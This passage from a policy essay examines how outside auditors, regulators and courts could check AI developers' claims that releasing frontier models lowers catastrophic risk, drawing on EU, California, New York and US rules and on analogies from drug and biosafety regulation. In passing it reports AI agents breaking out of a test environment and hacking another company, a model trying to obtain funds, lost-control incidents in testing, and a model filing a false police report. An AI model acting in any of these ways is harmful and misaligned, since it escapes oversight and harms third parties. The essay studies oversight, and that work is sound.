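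An auditor needs independence as well as access. For the August report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 spend 24 minutes reviewing the draft section on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the model disclosed its conflict of interest in the review and called the section largely faithful. It also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A quick review by a model with full access can be useful, but a company can't rely on it as evidence that the same model is safe.

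The policy sensibly bars human reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and says their organisation's success shouldn't depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic. The Trust has to approve the choice. But Anthropic still selects the candidates, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. A regulator or another outside body could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and guaranteeing its access for a fixed period.

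Timing is the weakest part of the current arrangement. METR's two reviews came out 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published the August report, and the later one appeared almost four months after the report's coverage ended. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days, but Anthropic sends them the report only around when the board and the Trust receive it. By then, the chief executive has made his decision and the public models in the report are already in use. An audit on this schedule comes too late to stop a mistaken decision, though it can improve the next one.

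Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. For a dangerous new model, the auditor should finish before the release. That would delay the release by some weeks, though a company could shorten the delay by letting the auditor follow the work as it happens.

Anthropic's newer terms move in this direction. On 15 October, it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analyses, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the older terms because they began their review before the announcement.

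Anthropic still has some control without a veto, as its heavy redactions to METR's October assessment show. For the November review, Anthropic could again redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that it had, and say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is a reasonable compromise when the details would help thieves or competitors, because readers who can't check the hidden evidence can at least know that a conclusion rests on it.

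OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also given METR access. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its deployment, which is better timing than Anthropic's August report received. Both companies also joined Anthropic and Meta in a pilot study of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model. Like the reviews of Anthropic, these exercises concerned risk, so they can't show whether a release does more good than harm. Of these arrangements, Anthropic's October terms provide the deepest continuing access, but Amodei notes that the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

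The last requirement is expertise, because METR specialises in testing AI systems and much of a net-risk claim concerns other things. Security specialists would have to check whether defenders repair the flaws that could shut down a power grid. Biologists would have to examine Anthropic's ranges for new weapons, including the implied figure of about ten capable actors. Economists would have to estimate how much revenue a release adds, how much of it pays for safety work, and how much the release speeds up rivals. The policy already allows Anthropic to divide a report among several reviewers. Someone would still have to combine their findings, because each specialist could approve one section without anyone noticing that the sections used different comparison cases.

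### Whether Anthropic can judge itself

Mowshowitz writes of the August verdict, "They would think that." He argues that a company can't be objective about whether its own existence benefits the world. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of dishonesty, and he says he can see both sides of the argument.

The financial stakes make this worse. In October, Anthropic presented its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. An unfavourable determination would have contradicted what the company was telling investors. The people who approve the determination also run the business that an unfavourable one would hurt. Even if they are sincere, they may examine an unwelcome estimate more closely than a welcome one.

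Anthropic itself disclosed most of the evidence used against it in this debate, including the missing biological filters, the errors in training and the existence of Model 2. Much of this disclosure was voluntary. Mowshowitz calls himself "a big fan" of the August report for this reason. If critics treat every admission as proof that a company is unusually reckless, its competitors will learn not to disclose their own problems.

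But the company chooses what to disclose, and outsiders can't tell how representative the published failures are. Mowshowitz says he would think slightly better of Anthropic if these failures make up a large share of its serious problems, but it would be bad news if they are a small sample of many or if worse ones remain hidden. This worry isn't only theoretical, since the August report contains a redacted incident.

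Members of Congress have run into the same limit. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the hacking incidents. One is how an Anthropic model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. Another is whether anyone had warned the company beforehand that such an incident could happen. An auditor with access to the transcripts and internal messages could probably answer both within days, and could publish the answers without waiting for Anthropic to decide they were worth disclosing.

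## What regulators can assess

Members of Congress could only ask Anthropic for answers, but a regulator with legal powers can compel a company to disclose what it knows, such as its test results. The regulator can't learn from the company when Chinese rivals will catch up, because no company knows that.

The parts of a net-risk claim fall into three groups.

| Part of the claim | Examples | What a regulator needs |
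|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Test results, safeguards, access rules, repairs made | The company's records and staff who can repeat some of the tests |
| Checkable with new powers | Rivals' capabilities, confidential usage data | The right to demand the same data from every developer |
| Forecasts and political judgements | Races between states, how a company will use its lead | An elected government willing to decide |

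For the hypothetical statement about giving a model to 200 vetted organisations, a regulator could check today whether those organisations fixed half of the severe flaws within 60 days. It would have to read a rival's internal plans to find out whether the rival hurried its own release in response. No document would confirm the estimate that five-year risk would be 2.9% instead of 3.2%, because it is a forecast.

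The verdict can depend on the forecasts of acceleration and the lead, even when everything else is sound. In the itemised account of a general release, the central estimates for misuse, misalignment, defence and safety research add up to −0.25 percentage points. Even if a regulator confirmed all four, the total would be +0.55 with acceleration and the lead at their unfavourable ends. The regulator can therefore certify the four estimates but should not certify the total.

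### What the law allows in December 2026

None of the main laws has a procedure for judging whether a release lowers catastrophic risk overall.

| Rules | May a company offset risk with benefits or rivals' risk? | What it must disclose | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No clause in the Act for benefits; unclear for rivals' risk, except in security | Risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly to the AI Office | Demand documents, test models, order fixes, restrict or recall a model, impose fines |
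| California's SB 53 | The law sets no limit on risk, so there is nothing to offset | A safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Seek penalties, but not block a model |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Seek penalties, but not block a model |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished | Nothing compulsory | Review models that companies volunteer |

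The European Union has the broadest powers. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. At Anthropic's annualized revenue in August, about $65 billion, 3% would be nearly $2 billion. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

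The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's hacking incidents after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One likely obstacle is that the incidents happened during tests, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If that exemption applies, the EU could recall a released model but might have little say over a more dangerous one that a company is still testing.

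Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets them. A company might try to include benefits in those criteria, though the AI Office could object. Williams and colleagues find the rules ambiguous about comparisons with rivals' models. The Code appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to guard against theft, but it is less clear whether the same reasoning can justify weaker safeguards against misuse or loss of control.

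California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies.

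Two clauses in SB 53 bear on net-risk claims. The first excludes from catastrophic risk any danger from information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This sets a pre-AI baseline, since a company can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. The second bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could be breaking the law if it announced that its release made the world safer when its own analysts had concluded the opposite. To prove a violation, the attorney general would need to show what the company knew when it made the announcement, but not how much the release actually changed the risk.

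The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

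Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that Congress has not regulated AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that was dangerous only in biology could fall outside it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order also bars its own use to create mandatory licensing.

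In practice the government has gone further. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking ability. This is probably the temporary restriction on foreign access to Fable 5 in June that Kahn (2026) mentions in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders can't tell whether officials would accept benefits to defenders, or the existence of a rival's similar model, as a reason to allow a release.

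### How drug regulators weigh benefits and risks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs the benefits of every new drug against its risks. The maker has to provide substantial evidence that the drug works, normally from trials that compare it with a placebo or another treatment. FDA reviewers then consider how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, what the drug's benefits and risks are, and whether doctors can manage the risks. They record the evidence and uncertainties for each of these, and usually don't combine them into one number.

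A trial of the painkiller Vioxx shows how much the choice of control group matters. In the trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 cases of ulcers, bleeding and similar problems per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 for those on naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck, Vioxx's maker, argued that naproxen might be protecting people's hearts, in which case Vioxx might not be harming them.

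A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, and patients on the placebo had 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after five years on sale. The early trial had measured a real difference, but nobody could tell which drug had caused it until researchers used a placebo. Comparing an AI model only with a rival's model likewise leaves it unclear how much danger each one adds.

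AI regulators could use control groups, as the FDA does, to test parts of a net-risk claim. They can't test the whole claim this way, because they can't give a model to one world and withhold it from another. Suppose 200 electricity companies want access to a model that finds software flaws. A regulator could have the developer give it to 100 of them, chosen at random, and count the severe flaws still unfixed in each group after 60 days. Comparing the groups would be a much better measure of the model's help to defenders than the total number of flaws found. The result would be evidence that the model lowers catastrophic risk only if those flaws could cause a catastrophe.

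The FDA also counts a narrower set of benefits than AI companies do. Merck couldn't have offset extra heart attacks by funding medical research or giving lawmakers good advice. If a regulator applied the same rule to Anthropic's Risk Reports, most of the benefits in them wouldn't count, because they come from the company's other work rather than from the model under review.

The FDA has less reason to accept a dangerous new treatment if patients already have a safe and effective one. AI companies that argue from marginal risk, by contrast, cite a dangerous rival as a reason to accept more danger from their own model.

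Drug regulation is weaker at dealing with harm to people who never took the drug, and harm to others is the main worry about AI misuse. In 2017, in response to the US opioid epidemic, the National Academies urged the FDA to consider the wider effects of approving an opioid, including effects on patients' households and the illegal market. Those effects depend on what dealers and users do, so a clinical trial is a poor way to measure them. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with almost every model.

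### The review of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Its defenders argue that it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. The defenders' argument is close to a net-risk claim, since they expect the research to prevent more pandemic deaths than it causes.

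Scientists' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of millions. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with such an influenza virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who did experiments of this kind, replied that a pandemic would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It then commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered a final report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. For accidents, Gryphon estimated how likely a virus was to leave the laboratory, how likely a resulting outbreak was to escape local control, and how many people it would then kill. It ran the same calculation for unaltered viruses and reported how much riskier the altered ones were. It examined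 theft and deliberate misuse separately.

Gryphon mostly avoided estimating absolute probabilities because data on human error in laboratories were too poor. Regulators can use ratios to identify the riskiest experiments, but not to judge whether an experiment is worth doing. Suppose an altered virus is five times as risky as the natural one. If work with the natural virus has a 1 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic each year, the alteration adds 4 in 10 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds 4 in 10,000. A vaccine benefit that outweighs the first increase might be far smaller than the second.

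The benefits were even harder to compare, because Gryphon assessed them in words, drawing on published research and interviews. It asked whether each benefit needed gain-of-function work or whether safer methods would do. Some of the people best placed to answer worked in the field and had a stake in its future. Gryphon gave the risks as ratios, so readers had no common unit for comparing them with the benefits. An absolute estimate would have had a very wide range, but it would have shown how much the conclusion depended on accident rates that nobody had measured.

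The analysis still influenced policy. In May 2016, the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a framework for reviewing risky projects individually. Reviewers had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that the framework was too vague about which projects needed review. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous work.

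The requirement to look for a safer method is probably the most useful part for AI. A regulator can ask why a company needs a general release when a restricted release would provide most of the same defence, and can judge the answer without knowing the total risk of catastrophe.

### At least as safe as the best existing system

The European rule called GAMAB requires a new transport system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. The name is short for a French phrase that Williams and colleagues translate as "globally at least as good". "Globally" means overall, so a new metro may have more accidents on its platforms if it has few enough in its tunnels.

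Suppose three comparable lines have 2, 5 and 20 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. Under this principle, the builder of a fourth has to match the line with 2, and can't use the line with 20 to justify a higher death rate. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

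Similar reasoning appears in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, officials may regard one more laboratory as a fairly small added risk, while a new pathogen would bring new dangers. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, so officials are comparing the new one with others that also have to meet a safety standard. A company that compares its AI model with a badly guarded rival has no assurance that the rival meets such a standard.

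Even if a company showed that its model was as safe as the best existing one, it wouldn't have shown that releasing the model lowered risk. The transport principle depends on people already accepting the danger of the best existing line, and nobody has established that they accept the danger of existing frontier models. Passengers on a new line have also often left an older one, while a new AI model can run alongside all the others, so the risks of losing control add up.

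### The options for regulators

Disclosure is the least intrusive option because it leaves decisions with the companies. It costs little and lets outsiders find errors that an official might miss. It is also easier for courts to enforce, because they can check a company's statement against its own records more easily than they can judge a forecast.

The case against relying on disclosure is that the company decides what to reveal. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its handling of the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public record omitted about two-thirds of them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,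 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but they show that regulators with a legal right to information may not get it quickly.

Punishing misleading statements can also discourage companies from making useful ones. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells regulators. A company can follow that advice by keeping its commitments or by making fewer of them. A legal duty to disclose particular facts reduces the temptation to commit to less.

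Accredited auditors can examine evidence that a company shouldn't publish, such as a working method for making a weapon. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a system in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. The system would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator the unredacted version and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review.

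To stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the better ones to companies. Public or pooled funding could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge. Such dependence was a problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities while the issuers paid their fees.

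Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't yet exist, and there may be too few qualified people. Anthropic's proposed reviews would cover the level of risk but not the benefits. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A model released just after one audit could be in use for almost six months before the next. The bill would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Anthropic opposes overriding those laws without an equally rigorous federal system.

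Licensing avoids that delay because a company needs permission before it releases the model. The case for licensing is strongest when a release is irreversible, since a fine can't recover published weights. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only it could easily meet. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

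Kahn's examples, such as restaurants, show that an industry can survive regulation, but delaying a frontier model can leave a power grid open to attack. A licensing agency could reduce this risk by quickly approving restricted release to defenders and taking longer over general release. It would also need published standards, because without them officials could use licensing decisions to punish a company they disliked, and the company would struggle to prove it.

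Anthropic has proposed ways to block dangerous models without requiring a licence. It offers them as options because it is less sure about this part of its proposals. An agency could act if the company hasn't completed its reports or evaluation, if the evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if the company's or evaluator's assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem, and limits on models already in use.

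None of those grounds mentions benefits or rivals' models. A company that lost on the fourth ground couldn't defend its model by arguing that it also helped defenders, so the scheme would be stricter than Anthropic's own risk-benefit determination. But one suggested protection against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the company and the evaluator both missed a danger, officials who had spotted it could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. That restriction would limit political abuse but waste whatever expertise the agency has.

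A regulator could instead make its own estimate of the risk from all models together. Five companies could each truthfully report that their model adds no marginal risk even though the models have jointly tripled the danger, and only a body with data from every developer could detect this. Bank supervisors similarly test all large banks against the same hypothetical recession. An AI regulator could give every developer the same attack scenario and combine the results.

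This option needs the most expertise and relies on the weakest methods. The regulator couldn't compel foreign developers to comply if they stayed out of its market, and spies would target it because it would hold every company's secrets. A single official figure might look more certain than it was. Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it would be more honest, but a range would be harder to enforce as a limit.

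The simplest rule would set a ceiling on the risk a model may add and ignore its benefits. Companies then couldn't use a speculative benefit to excuse a measurable danger, and the regulator wouldn't have to forecast what China will do. The regulator would still have to estimate the added risk, which is difficult.

In US food law, the Delaney Clause of 1958 barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however useful it was. In 1977, the FDA proposed banning saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Many people with diabetes relied on the sweetener, and Congress blocked the ban that year. Later research found that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a mechanism that doesn't apply to people. A rule that excludes benefits can lose political support when the benefits are obvious and cause losses when the evidence of harm is wrong.

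A ceiling on added risk could also forbid a release that lowers risk overall. In the itemised account, restricted release adds 0.10 percentage points of risk and removes 0.40. A ceiling of 0.05 points would ban it, although it is the safest of the three choices. A regulator could keep a strict ceiling for general release and allow exceptions for restricted releases that it can observe and reverse. To keep its exception, the company would have to show measured results, such as repairs. This would count benefits that someone can check and exclude those that depend on forecasts.

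### What a court can judge

Courts may have to consider net-risk claims before any regulator does. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying models more capable than the best they had on that date, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

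The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks or hack other people's computers. The nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. In both kinds of case, California courts may weigh the harm from a defendant's conduct against its usefulness. The companies could therefore defend themselves with a net-benefit claim, citing medical research as well as better security.

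A judge is well placed to decide whether past events happened and what the companies knew. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company, an incident OpenAI has acknowledged. It also describes an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge can use witness testimony and computer logs to settle disputes about incidents like these.

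The complaint also cites the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". This is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't measure what the injunction would achieve. Suppose the chance is 25% now. The injunction might lower it to 15% by slowing the whole field, or raise it to 30% if less careful developers abroad took over. The judge would need to compare the risk with and without the injunction, which would bind only the defendants.

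The nonprofits' complaint answers the argument from rivals by objecting that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable", Swenson reports. This is persuasive as a principle of responsibility, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to another factory upstream, but it doesn't settle whether stopping these companies would make a catastrophe less likely. A court could find the companies' conduct unlawful without answering that question, but would find the question harder to avoid when choosing a remedy.

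Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial but the case for this injunction is much weaker. He objects that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Engineers can't predict everything about aircraft either, but regulators allow people to fly because the industry can measure and manage the risks. The nonprofits could answer that aircraft have a long accident record, while the newest AI models have almost none.

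The injunction would also be hard to enforce. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview on CoBench, so whether a new model is "more capable" can depend on the test. A judge or court-appointed expert would have to choose the tests, and companies would then have a reason to make their models look weak on them.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A court could supervise such an order without estimating the probability of catastrophe, by checking whether an overseer exists, has access and has approved a project. The motion is still pending, but according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that after Florida's filing it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

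Another lawsuit, by contrast, alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. If the claim succeeds, companies could be liable for arranging a joint slowdown even if they believe it would lower catastrophic risk. A court can decide whether existing competition law forbids such an agreement, but only a legislature can change the law to permit one, with conditions that keep it from becoming an ordinary cartel.
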